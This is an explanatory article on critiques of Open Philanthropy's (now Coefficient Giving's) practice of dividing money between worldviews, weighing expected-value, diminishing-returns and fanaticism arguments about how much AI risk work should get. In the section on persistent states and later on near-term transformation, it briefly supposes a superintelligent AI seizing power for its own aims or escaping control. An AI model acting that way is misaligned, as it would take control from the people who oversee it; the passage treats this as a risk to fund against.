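# Critiques of worldview diversification as applied to AI risk funding

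## How Open Philanthropy came to divide its money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American philanthropic funder and adviser. It is the largest philanthropic funder of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and it also pays for malaria nets, campaigns to get hens out of cages, vaccine trials and housing reform. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It divides the money between several "worldviews", a practice it calls worldview diversification, instead of scoring all the causes on one scale and giving everything to the highest scorer. Each worldview is a set of highly debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours a different kind of giving. The money for work on AI risk comes from one worldview's share.

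Some critics think Open Philanthropy's own reasoning, followed through, would send nearly all the money to AI. Others think AI already gets more than the evidence for it can support. Still others doubt that a principle determines how the money is split, and believe the split follows what the donors want. All of them dispute reasons that Open Philanthropy first gave publicly at length in 2016 and has revised since.

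### The donors and their advisers

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Tuna worked as a reporter for the Wall Street Journal. They founded Good Ventures in 2011, intending to give away the vast majority of their wealth. They recall in *Our Story* that most of the people they asked for advice told them to follow their passions, which did not help much because they wanted to do as much good as possible, whatever the cause. The turning point was a conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Karnofsky told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodised salt easily prevents, and they began to wonder how many other problems were like it.

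The result was GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could consider any cause, while GiveWell went on recommending health charities with strong evidence behind them. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* dates the move beyond global health to 2013, when staff began to look into scientific research and global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from events such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI. A year later the project took the name Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that it needed its own brand because it was becoming "extremely different" from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, so Tuna and Moskovitz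 rely on the organisation to find and assess grants for them.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) calls his shift from sceptic to advocate on AI risk a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on it. When he first encountered the idea in 2007, he found parts of it intriguing and parts of it senseless. He could not see why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems whose goals match what people want. He guessed that the experts had good reasons not to worry and were not bothering to state them. Then he got to know AI researchers, watched how they received Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had the expertise he had been waiting to hear from. Over the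 same years he came to put less weight on feedback loops, the cycle of trying, measuring and adjusting that makes a health programme easy to trust. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its support for AI safety from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

The malaria grants continued, and both kinds of giving have since grown. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that commitments to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 had reached $4.5 billion. In the same year, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* called for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving will now give a malaria charity any equity it receives from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies,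 so that its AI policy work stays credibly independent.

### The 2016 essay

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016) set out the reasoning for spreading money this widely. It defined a worldview as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. Someone may prefer malaria nets to AI safety research because of a belief about facts (nobody can predict the long-term future), morality (people alive now have a stronger claim than people who may never exist), or method (a calculation built on guesses deserves little trust). In practice these beliefs come in bundles, which Karnofsky thought very hard to separate. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible. The split need not be even, and the essay did not specify what share each worldview should get.

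Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. A donor who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should therefore rate the hen campaigns 10,000 times better than the malaria charity. A donor who values the person's year 10 to 100 times as highly should still rate them 100 to 1,000 times better, while a donor who thinks chickens do not suffer in a way that matters should give them no value. The two causes are roughly equal only within a narrow range of moral weights, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the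 truth to lie in that range.

Karnofsky thought that much the same held for other pairs of causes, including global catastrophic risks, though the figures there are much harder to find. In other words, one worldview is probably a much better guide than the rest. A donor who wants the highest expected value (the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability) therefore has a reason to put everything behind the worldview that seems best. If it seems 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% to 10% chance that it is right would be enough to justify this. Investors have a reason to diversify because ruin would hurt them more than doubling their fortune would help them, but a foundation whose grants achieve nothing faces nothing like bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk in this sense, so Karnofsky could not defend diversification as simple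 caution.

His defence rested on two other judgements, one of them about the depth of his uncertainty. He could imagine clearer thinking showing any of several worldviews to be the best one to act on, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each still rejected it. He contrasted his view with that of people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be wrong, because the payoff would be so large if they were right. He thought such people left themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds. His own uncertainty was harder to model, and he likened it to "cluster thinking", his term for weighing many rough arguments together without letting any one settle the matter. Overall, he placed the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark of expected value".

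The other judgement was that spending on a cause has diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar does less good than the one before. He thought a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year over the following decade, to fund the best opportunities, help the field grow and attract other donors. His rough guess was that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. The exception was cash transfers to the global poor, where he saw little sign of diminishing returns.

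If both judgements are right, spreading the money can raise its expected value even when one worldview looks better than the others, because the first dollars in a good cause may do more than the last dollars in the best one. Karnofsky himself noted that this argument works only among worldviews whose expected values are reasonably similar, and that a worldview whose opportunities were better by orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The argument therefore depends heavily on the "ballpark" claim, which the essay supports more by describing his state of mind than by calculation.

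Another of Karnofsky's arguments does not depend on a common scale. He supposed that the worldviews belong to different people, whose values would still differ however much they learned, and who bargain before any of them knows how much money each will have. This is a veil of ignorance, though Karnofsky noted that his version differs from John Rawls's, which is the best known. The bargainers might well agree that whoever ends up vastly richer than the others must put some money into everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By Karnofsky's rough figures, the rich party gives up about half of what it could have achieved for its own cause, but each party gains far more in the cases where someone else is rich. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split the winnings. A funder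 who honours the bargain without having made it is acting on an idea of fairness, which is why Karnofsky described this argument as in some sense the opposite of the one from expected value.

The next reason was option value. A foundation needs years to hire specialists, learn a field and build up its grantees, so a funder that already works in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if its opinions change. Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI only recently, and he thought it very possible that in ten years a different worldview from the current favourite would look by far the strongest. Experience in many causes would also make the organisation useful to donors who share its general aim but not its best guess.

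The remaining benefits were practical. Staff can apply lessons from a crowded field to a neglected one. Journalists who see a range of causes, some easy to sympathise with, get a more accurate idea of the funder's motives. The work stays interesting, which helps with morale and recruiting, though Karnofsky said this would not justify the policy by itself. And a funder that makes long-shot grants in ten different causes can reasonably hope for a success or two, so it would learn something if none succeeded. If it put all its money into one long shot, such as AI risk, which Karnofsky thought more likely than not to yield nothing, it might never find out whether its judgement was good.

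Karnofsky argued for diversification only when a funder is deeply uncertain between several worldviews that it finds highly plausible and would face strongly diminishing returns if it put everything behind one. He did not recommend it to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. He also admitted that he had worked out little about how to do it. At the time, Open Philanthropy compared grants very roughly with cash transfers and had enough money to make every grant that looked strong by the standards of its own cause, so funding one worldview did not yet mean giving less to another.

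### The buckets of 2018

Open Philanthropy expected its giving to grow significantly and wanted budgets to plan by, so in a 2018 update on cause prioritisation it proposed dividing its capital into buckets. Each bucket is a share of the money for one worldview, and staff spend it by that worldview's standard.

Two disagreements defined the buckets. The larger one was over longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh very heavily, or decisively, in present decisions. The "long-termist" worldview of 2018 made the moral claim that bringing a happy person into existence counts for at least 1% as much as turning an existing person's low wellbeing into high wellbeing. It also made the methodological claim that one can sensibly give money based on claims about how philanthropy changes the odds of a vast and flourishing civilisation. A "near-termist" might judge grants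 by the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or might count future generations but cap the benefit to them at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. Karnofsky, who wrote the update, leaned intuitively against the long-termist view of population ethics, but he saw a chance of "easily over 10%" that he would one day value preventing extinction at a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today implies.

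The other disagreement was about animals. Under an "animal-inclusive" view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help have at least 1% of a human's moral weight, while under a "human-centric" view they in effect have none. The two disagreements allow four combinations of views, but Open Philanthropy expected long-termists to favour nearly the same grants whatever they thought of animals, so it arrived at three buckets.

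Open Philanthropy called measuring everything in one unit the default approach, and expected it to put effectively all the money behind a single worldview. It also doubted that a neutral unit exists, because the choice of unit can reverse the recommendation even when the credences stay the same. If the unit is an improved human life, a chicken is worth at least 0.01 units on the animal-inclusive view and nothing on the human-centric view. A 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view then gives a chicken an expected weight of at least 0.001 units, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If the unit is instead an improved chicken life, a human is worth fewer than 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so a 10% credence in the human-centric view is enough to favor humans decisively. Karnofsky found the first method more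 intuitive but could name no clear principle for preferring it. Open Philanthropy uses the term "incommensurability" for this lack of a common scale on which to compare what two worldviews achieve.

The update gave further reasons for dividing the money. Many near-termists distrust speculative calculations, so a funder that uses one to settle their dispute with longtermists has assumed part of what is in dispute. An all-longtermist portfolio would consist mostly of work whose effects nobody can observe, which would make it hard to learn or to build a track record. Karnofsky also felt that a rare chance to do an enormous amount of good by one plausible worldview should take priority over an ordinary amount of good by another. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million grant improves two million years of human life, about 1,000 times the usual return for human-centred giving. He would have funded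 it even though chicken campaigns still scored more than twice as high on the common metric.

To set the size of each bucket, staff would weigh how plausible each worldview is and how much is at stake if it is right. They would also consider what deals the worldviews might make if each were a person with its own goals, and allow for practical needs. Interested staff members would each write down the shares they preferred and discuss the differences. The funders of Good Ventures would then make the final decision. The table gives the tentative results that Open Philanthropy expected in 2018.

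| Allocation | Standard for grants | Expected size |
|---|---|---|
| Long-termist | Better odds of a good long-run outcome for civilisation | At least 50% of capital |
| Near-termist, human-centric | Improvement in human lives over a shorter horizon | No figure |
| Near-termist, animal-inclusive | The same horizon, with significant weight on animals | "Substantial", no figure |
| Straightforward charity | Help to the less fortunate on plain reasoning and evidence | About 10% of capital |
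| Policy-oriented causes | Mixed, partly to gain experience and attract staff | At least $50 million a year |
| Scientific research | Mixed, partly to gain experience and attract advisers | At least $50 million a year |

The last three rows are not worldviews, and they overlap with the first three. "Straightforward charity" was money set aside for helping poor people in ways backed by clear evidence, regardless of the other calculations. In practice, it would go to GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky wanted it partly as a costly signal of good values. He conceded that he had no highly satisfying explanation of why it mattered, but the rest of the organisation's board, including Tuna and Moskovitz, shared the intuition. The 10% was a minimum, so if the rest of the process sent less than that to straightforward charity, the funder would make up the difference.

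The scheme also stopped holding all grants to a single benchmark. An AI safety grant would now have to do more good per dollar than the last dollar the long-termist bucket would otherwise spend, and a malaria grant would face the equivalent test in its own bucket. The two would be compared only when someone decided how large each bucket should be.

### Philosophers, economists and the train to crazy town

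Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, worked on how it should divide its money between worldviews. She described two methods in a 2021 podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. A funder could divide the money according to its credence in each worldview, or it could find a way to compare value across worldviews and give everything to the one with the most at stake. She thought most reasonable ways of making that comparison would favour longtermism, even for someone who gave it only a minority of their credence. She would personally have mixed the two methods and made some allowance for agreements between worldviews.

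Cotra's account of the near-termist side differs in emphasis from the 2018 definitions. Her near-termist colleagues gave some weight to future people. They funded Target Malaria, an attempt to eradicate the disease, partly because later generations would benefit. But they declined to follow a philosophical argument all the way to the conclusion that only existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) matters. She compared the argument to a "train going to crazy town". The near-termists get off before the stop where existential risk becomes the only priority, while the longtermists stay on, perhaps with further stops ahead.

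Cotra also described the two sides as teams with different strengths. The longtermists were trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers, and to win by choosing the right goal. The near-termists were trying to be the best utilitarian economists, working through lists of hundreds of possible causes and estimating how many lives each would improve per dollar. The longtermists used numbers far less. Their chosen fields might contain ten people, and they spent most of their effort persuading others that the work was reasonable at all. On this account, the split is partly a bet on two styles of philanthropy. Cotra did not claim a rigorous philosophical basis for declining to follow the utilitarian argument all the way. She thought that an institution trying out thoughtful, broadly utilitarian giving should avoid tying its whole value to one very specific idea of what that means.

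### The current statement

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the organisation's current explanation of the policy, lists four worldviews. Global Health and Wellbeing prioritises evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people. Global Catastrophic Risk, which covers AI, aims to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. Scientific and Technological Progress supports improvements in discovery and innovation that compound over time, and the Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern beyond humans. None of the four is now named after longtermism. In 2018 the organisation set money aside for science largely for practical reasons, but science now has its own worldview.

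The order of the arguments has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky began with expected value and raised incommensurability as a doubt about whether it made sense to think in those terms. In 2018 he was still unsure how far incommensurability applied. Coefficient Giving now calls incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify, and no longer argues from a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. It argues that its worldviews disagree about what kind of thing matters, and that a common currency, such as the value of saving one human life today, would misdescribe some of them. For example, someone who weighs animal and human suffering equally may seem to another person to be missing what is distinctively bad about human suffering, and more evidence would not settle their disagreement.

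Coefficient Giving also argues from diminishing returns, and this argument is meant to hold even if a common scale exists. It grants that the argument has less force when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the rest, but says that, given incommensurability, it does not believe this is the case. The argument from diminishing returns therefore depends on the argument from incommensurability. Coefficient Giving gives no separate reply to someone who accepts a common scale and thinks AI risk scores far higher on it than malaria does.

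Open Philanthropy repeats Karnofsky's case against diversification, including the point that philanthropists can take more risk than investors, and calls its own view of incommensurability controversial. It gives to each worldview according to how credible it finds that worldview overall, and accepts that this will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It offers no precise formula for the balance and publishes no target shares alongside the statement. It says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominates.

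## The expected-value argument for giving AI nearly everything

A funder who believes in a common scale, and wants to do as much good on it as possible, can object to worldview diversification. So many people may live in the future that even slightly reducing the risk of losing that future is worth more than anything else money can buy, and much of that risk comes from AI. On this argument, health charities and campaigns for hens should get almost nothing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published an early version in 2003, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill expressed it in dollar terms in 2021.

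### How large the future might be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around an average one. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers can run human minds, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom considered the exact numbers less important than the fact that they are huge.

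Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, even though the value of settling space sooner seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do today is likely to bring settlement forward by more than a few decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He argued that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare can reduce all of ethics to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" He reached a weaker conclusion for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. The case for AI work based on present lives is a separate argument.

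Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, used much smaller numbers. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to start about a century from now. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives in expectation. An average of this kind depends almost entirely on the largest scenario a person takes at all seriously. For example, a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives by itself. Because some readers would not want the conclusion to depend on remote possibilities, Greaves and MacAskill also ran the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ lives. The lowest figure assumes that ten billion people a century live on Earth for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, and that nobody ever settles space or builds a conscious computer. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short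 guide to their paper, gets the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes even figures of this size, arguing that a species that faces high risks every century should not expect a long future.

### What a dollar can change

A vast future matters to a funder only if money spent now can affect it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the foreseeable effects of some decisions fade over time. They looked for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which are conditions that last an extremely long time once the world enters them. A grant that changes the odds of entering such a state has an effect that does not fade. Extinction is the plainest example of a persistent state. Another would be rule by a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Such a system might seize power to pursue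 its own aims, or a dictator might build it and hand over control so that the regime never ends.

They then had to estimate how much a grant changes the odds, and acknowledged that they had no hard quantitative evidence for AI. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, well below the 5% median in a survey they cite of 352 AI researchers. They also assumed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers existential risk by one part in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one part in a trillion. Multiplying this reduction by the number of future lives gives the expected benefit.

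They used mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, as a comparison. They also analyzed two other risks, using published estimates of the cost of strengthening health systems against pandemics and of finding the remaining large asteroids. The table gives the expected number of lives that each $100 adds or saves, counting only near-term lives for the nets.

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
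|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Mosquito nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Even with the smallest future, AI work beats nets by 4,000 to one, while pandemic work falls slightly behind nets and asteroid detection falls far behind. So for someone who refuses to count on space settlement or digital minds, the argument supports AI work but gives little support to the other two.

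The AI row also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures start from astronomers' surveys and an estimate of what the remaining search would cost, whereas the AI figures are two philosophers' judgement of what would be conservative. Greaves and MacAskill show how much the result depends on these figures. If only 10¹⁴ lives are to come, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, and spending it on bed nets saves 25 times as many. They find that combination of beliefs unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. They also list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest parts of their case.

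The argument also depends on the moral premise that future welfare counts as much as present welfare, because even a modest yearly discount would shrink the value of the distant future to almost nothing. At least for AI, it does not depend on the belief that creating happy people is good. A world under the permanent control of a hostile AI or an immortal dictatorship could still have an enormous population, human or digital, and preventing that outcome would make those lives better without necessarily adding to their number. A donor who sees no loss in people never being born can therefore reject much of the argument about asteroids, but would find the argument about AI harder to reject.

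### Whether AI is the largest risk

For years, longtermists took their ranking of risks largely from Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI that does not share human goals, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. These were rough personal judgements, made before ChatGPT was released.

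Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI is only about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's figures make a dollar spent on AI 5,000 times as effective as one spent on pandemics. Most of that gap comes from their assumptions about what the money buys. For pandemics, they used a deliberately high price for a broad programme of health spending that was not designed to prevent extinction. A funder who looked for the best biosecurity grants would probably find AI's lead much smaller. The expert judgement of the time gives fairly good support to the premise that AI is the largest risk, but that premise does not establish that AI deserves nearly all the money spent on existential risk.

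In the last couple of years, people who expect AI to transform society soon have added an argument for concentrating on it that doesn't rely on astronomical numbers. If superintelligent AI arrives and does what people want, it will solve many of the problems that other causes work on. If it arrives and escapes control, the other work will have been for nothing. Either way, projects that take twenty years to produce results are poor investments. This argument has some force against slow projects, such as building a research field, but very little against bed nets, which protect children this year. It also assumes a fast and thorough transition. Some problems may outlast the arrival of very capable AI because they depend on laws and public attitudes, and because both sides of a dispute will have AI. And if the coming decade is too unpredictable to plan for, much of the long-range work on AI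 policy has the same problem.

### Ten times the money for twice the good

Karnofsky guesses that returns diminish such that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. This guess is specific enough that one can calculate from it how a funder should divide a budget.

If good doubles whenever money grows tenfold, then good grows as money to the power 0.30, since 10^0.30 is about 2. Ten times the money does only twice the good, so the last dollar does a fifth as much good as before. To do the most good in total, a funder should move money between worldviews until the last dollar does equally well in each. A worldview that does five times as much good with the same money should therefore get ten times as much funding.

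In general, the funder wants to divide a fixed budget to maximize the total of w × m^0.30 across all the worldviews, where w is a worldview's weight (how much good it does with a given sum, compared with the others) and m is its money. At the best split, one more dollar does the same amount of extra good in every worldview. That amount is proportional to w × m^(−0.70), so m must be proportional to w^(1/0.70), or about w^1.43.

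In a footnote to his 2016 essay, Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the other nine. Let X be the good that one of the nine does with a tenth of the budget. An even split then achieves 14X, of which 5X comes from the best worldview, while putting everything into the best one achieves only 10X. He compared only these two options, but an uneven split does better than both. By the rule above, the best worldview should get ten times as much money as each of the others, or 53% of the budget, which raises the total to 15.7X. The next table repeats the calculation for larger gaps between the best worldview and the rest.

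| Best worldview, compared with each of the other nine | Its share at the best split | Good from an even split | Good from giving it everything | Good from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as good | 53% | 14X | 10X | 15.7X |
| 10 times | 75% | 19X | 20X | 24.5X |
| 100 times | 99% | 109X | 200X | 201.7X |
| 1,000 times | 99.95% | 1,009X | 2,000X | 2,000.6X |

Karnofsky's even split is no longer better than going all in once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. At 100 times, diversifying in any proportion gains the funder less than 1%. Karnofsky had conceded that his argument works only if worldviews are reasonably similar in expected value, and these figures indicate how similar they must be. A ratio of five or ten to one still justifies substantial diversification, but the ratios in the expected-value argument for AI are in the thousands at the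 very least. At the 4,000 to one that Greaves and MacAskill get from their smallest estimate of the future's size, a funder dividing $1 billion between AI and bed nets by this rule would spend about $7,000 on nets.

His own figures from 2018 support the same conclusion. He gave a chance of over 10% that preventing extinction is worth a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved would suggest. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, that makes it worth at least 100 billion times the simple count.

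Karnofsky's second version of the example looks more favourable to his case. Suppose the estimates contain mistakes, so that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. The even split then achieves at least 1,008X, while going all in on the apparent favourite achieves about 208X on average, so diversifying does nearly five times as well. But beforehand, each worldview has a one in ten chance of being the hidden winner, which makes the favourite's expected value about 104X and that of each of the others roughly 101X. The supposed mistakes have reduced a lead of five to one to near equality. The example therefore supports funding malaria nets only if they are about as likely as AI work to turn out enormously better than they look. Karnofsky thought that unforeseen knock-on effects could produce such surprises. Greaves and MacAskill allow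 that nets might, for all they know, be the best way to improve the far future, but think it unlikely, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if the charity that does most for people now also did most for people in a million years.

A defender of diversification can instead dispute the shape of the returns curve. The rule that ten times the money does twice the good was a guess, and Karnofsky offered it for budgets around the tens of millions of dollars a year. If AI safety ran out of people and projects worth funding, further money would achieve nothing and should go elsewhere, however high the stakes. That would justify a split far more strongly than a smooth decline in returns, which gives weak support even when the alternative, such as nets or cash transfers, has roughly constant returns. Suppose the last dollar of a $50 million AI budget does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar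 spent on nets. Under Karnofsky's rule, the AI budget would have to grow almost 20,000-fold, to nearly $1 trillion a year, before a dollar spent on nets did as much good as another dollar spent on AI.

The longtermists' own claims are also about marginal spending. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that their argument depends crucially on the problem being neglected. As evidence, they noted that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, was spending under $30 million a year on it. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already put 10% of its income into the best long-term work. Greaves and Tarsney likewise observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case concerns the present marginal value of reducing a few risks. It is easier to show that the next dollar should go to AI than to show that the next several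 billion should. How quickly returns to AI grants have fallen has to be judged from the spending record.

### The price of refusing long shots

Many people understand the arithmetic but are reluctant to accept its conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for preferring such gambles no matter how small the chance, as long as the prize is large enough. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a version for bad outcomes, in which, for any terrible outcome, a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater disaster is worse.

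A funder might hope to protect other causes by rejecting fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this has serious drawbacks. In their example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years at a probability another 0.1% lower, and keeps making offers on the same pattern. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

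Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three drawbacks. It can be reckless, their word for fanatical, and approve of the whole sequence. It can be timid, and at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning no matter how large the prize offered in return. Or it can hold that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C, which makes it hard to rank anything.

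Timidity is the natural choice for a funder who wants to keep buying bed nets. The cap on future people that Open Philanthropy suggested for near-termists in 2018 is a version of it. With a cap, no future can be large enough to outweigh everything else. But if the total value of good lives has a ceiling, how much good we can do depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. If there were enough happy civilisations in galaxies we can never reach, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would matter very little. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible, and it is especially awkward for someone who adopted the cap in order to help the poor.

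The rule of ignoring very small probabilities has a different problem. Any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. "Ten years of happy life" covers countless slightly different decades, each with a tiny chance of happening, so the rule gives different advice depending on how finely we divide the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme good and bad results of each gamble, but the repaired rule is still timid.

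Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), adds what he calls the Indology objection. Someone who rejects fanaticism and is unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley may prefer the safe option while knowing that they would prefer the gamble once they learned the history, whatever it was. Russell is not persuaded by this argument or by Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism.

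According to Beckstead and Thomas, fanaticism also has a drawback, because fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, however certain. A longtermist who accepts recklessness in order to fund AI safety therefore has no obvious way to consistently refuse a preacher who promises an infinite reward.

The argument for AI may not depend on fanaticism, though. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and $100 million has a one in a million chance. The latter is about the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. An individual giving $10,000 has a far smaller chance of averting catastrophe, so the objection applies more strongly to small donors than to a large foundation. The estimate of 10²⁴ lives does depend on improbable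 space settlement scenarios, but a funder can reject those and use the smallest estimate, on which AI still leads by 4,000 to one. To avoid that result by ignoring small chances, a funder would have to ignore chances as large as one in 100,000, which few people do when their own lives are at risk.

Some people favour diversification simply because they worry that they might be badly wrong. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* models this worry with a decision-maker who divides money between two causes of unknown value. The model leaves out diminishing returns because they could justify a split by themselves. A decision-maker who maximises expected value then gives everything to whichever cause looks better. Suppose the decision-maker instead chooses the split with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much more good the best split would have done. If neither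 cause can do harm, each then gets money in proportion to the most good it might do.

This does produce a split, but malaria charities could still get almost nothing. If the most that AI work might achieve is 4,000 times the most that nets might achieve, AI still gets 99.98% of the money. The rule protects other causes only if someone first sets a modest ceiling on what AI work might achieve, and the note concedes that such ceilings are arbitrary.

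Caution about one's own record also has a moral drawback, which a reader pointed out in reply to the note. In the reader's example, a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people in need or be certain of helping one of them, chosen by coin toss. Each person would prefer a 60% chance of help to a 50% chance. A sufficiently cautious donor still picks the coin toss to be sure of helping someone, which worsens both people's prospects. Caution about the state of the world, rather than one's own contribution to it, favours AI safety, because a cautious person wants to avoid catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill think this strengthens the longtermist case.

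### Doing without a common scale

All of this arithmetic assumes that the quantities can be measured on one scale, and Coefficient Giving now relies mainly on denying that they can. If there is no exchange rate between a flourishing future and a child saved from malaria, then "4,000 times better" has no meaning, and the funder is free to support both.

The denial is less convincing for AI and malaria than for hens and people. A donor who ignores hens and a donor who counts them disagree about who matters. A malaria donor and an AI donor may agree that every human life matters equally, and even on what saving a life is worth. They may instead disagree about whether anyone can predict the effect of an AI grant, which is a question about evidence. When they do disagree about values, it is mostly about whether it is bad that possible people never come to exist, and the argument about AI takeover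 depends only partly on the answer. A funder who relies on incommensurability here has to show that the disagreement is about values that no evidence could reconcile, rather than about whether the grants work.

Without a common scale, nobody can say that diversifying does more good in total, so the funder loses the argument from diminishing returns. The funder also loses any straightforward way to give a cause a larger share because more is at stake in it, which Open Philanthropy wanted to keep. In 2018 it considered a funder who gives 80% credence to worldview A and 20% to worldview B, where B's opportunities, if B is correct, are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A were correct. Splitting by credence gives B 20% of the budget. Multiplying credence by stakes makes B 250 times as good in expectation, and Karnofsky's rule for diminishing returns would then give it 99.96%. Open Philanthropy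 said that it would probably settle somewhere between the two approaches.

The longtermist allocation of at least half the capital was a compromise of this kind. It sounds reasonable, but almost any share from 20% to nearly 100% would also have been a compromise. Critics who want AI to get far more can say that the funder admitted that the stakes matter and then declined to allocate its money accordingly.

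### Using a calculation to settle whether to trust calculations

The strongest reply to this argument seems to be about method. Many people distrust speculation about the distant future because it has, or seems to have, a poor record. Open Philanthropy called it "question-begging" to answer them with an expected-value calculation that depends almost entirely on a speculative estimate of the value of future generations.

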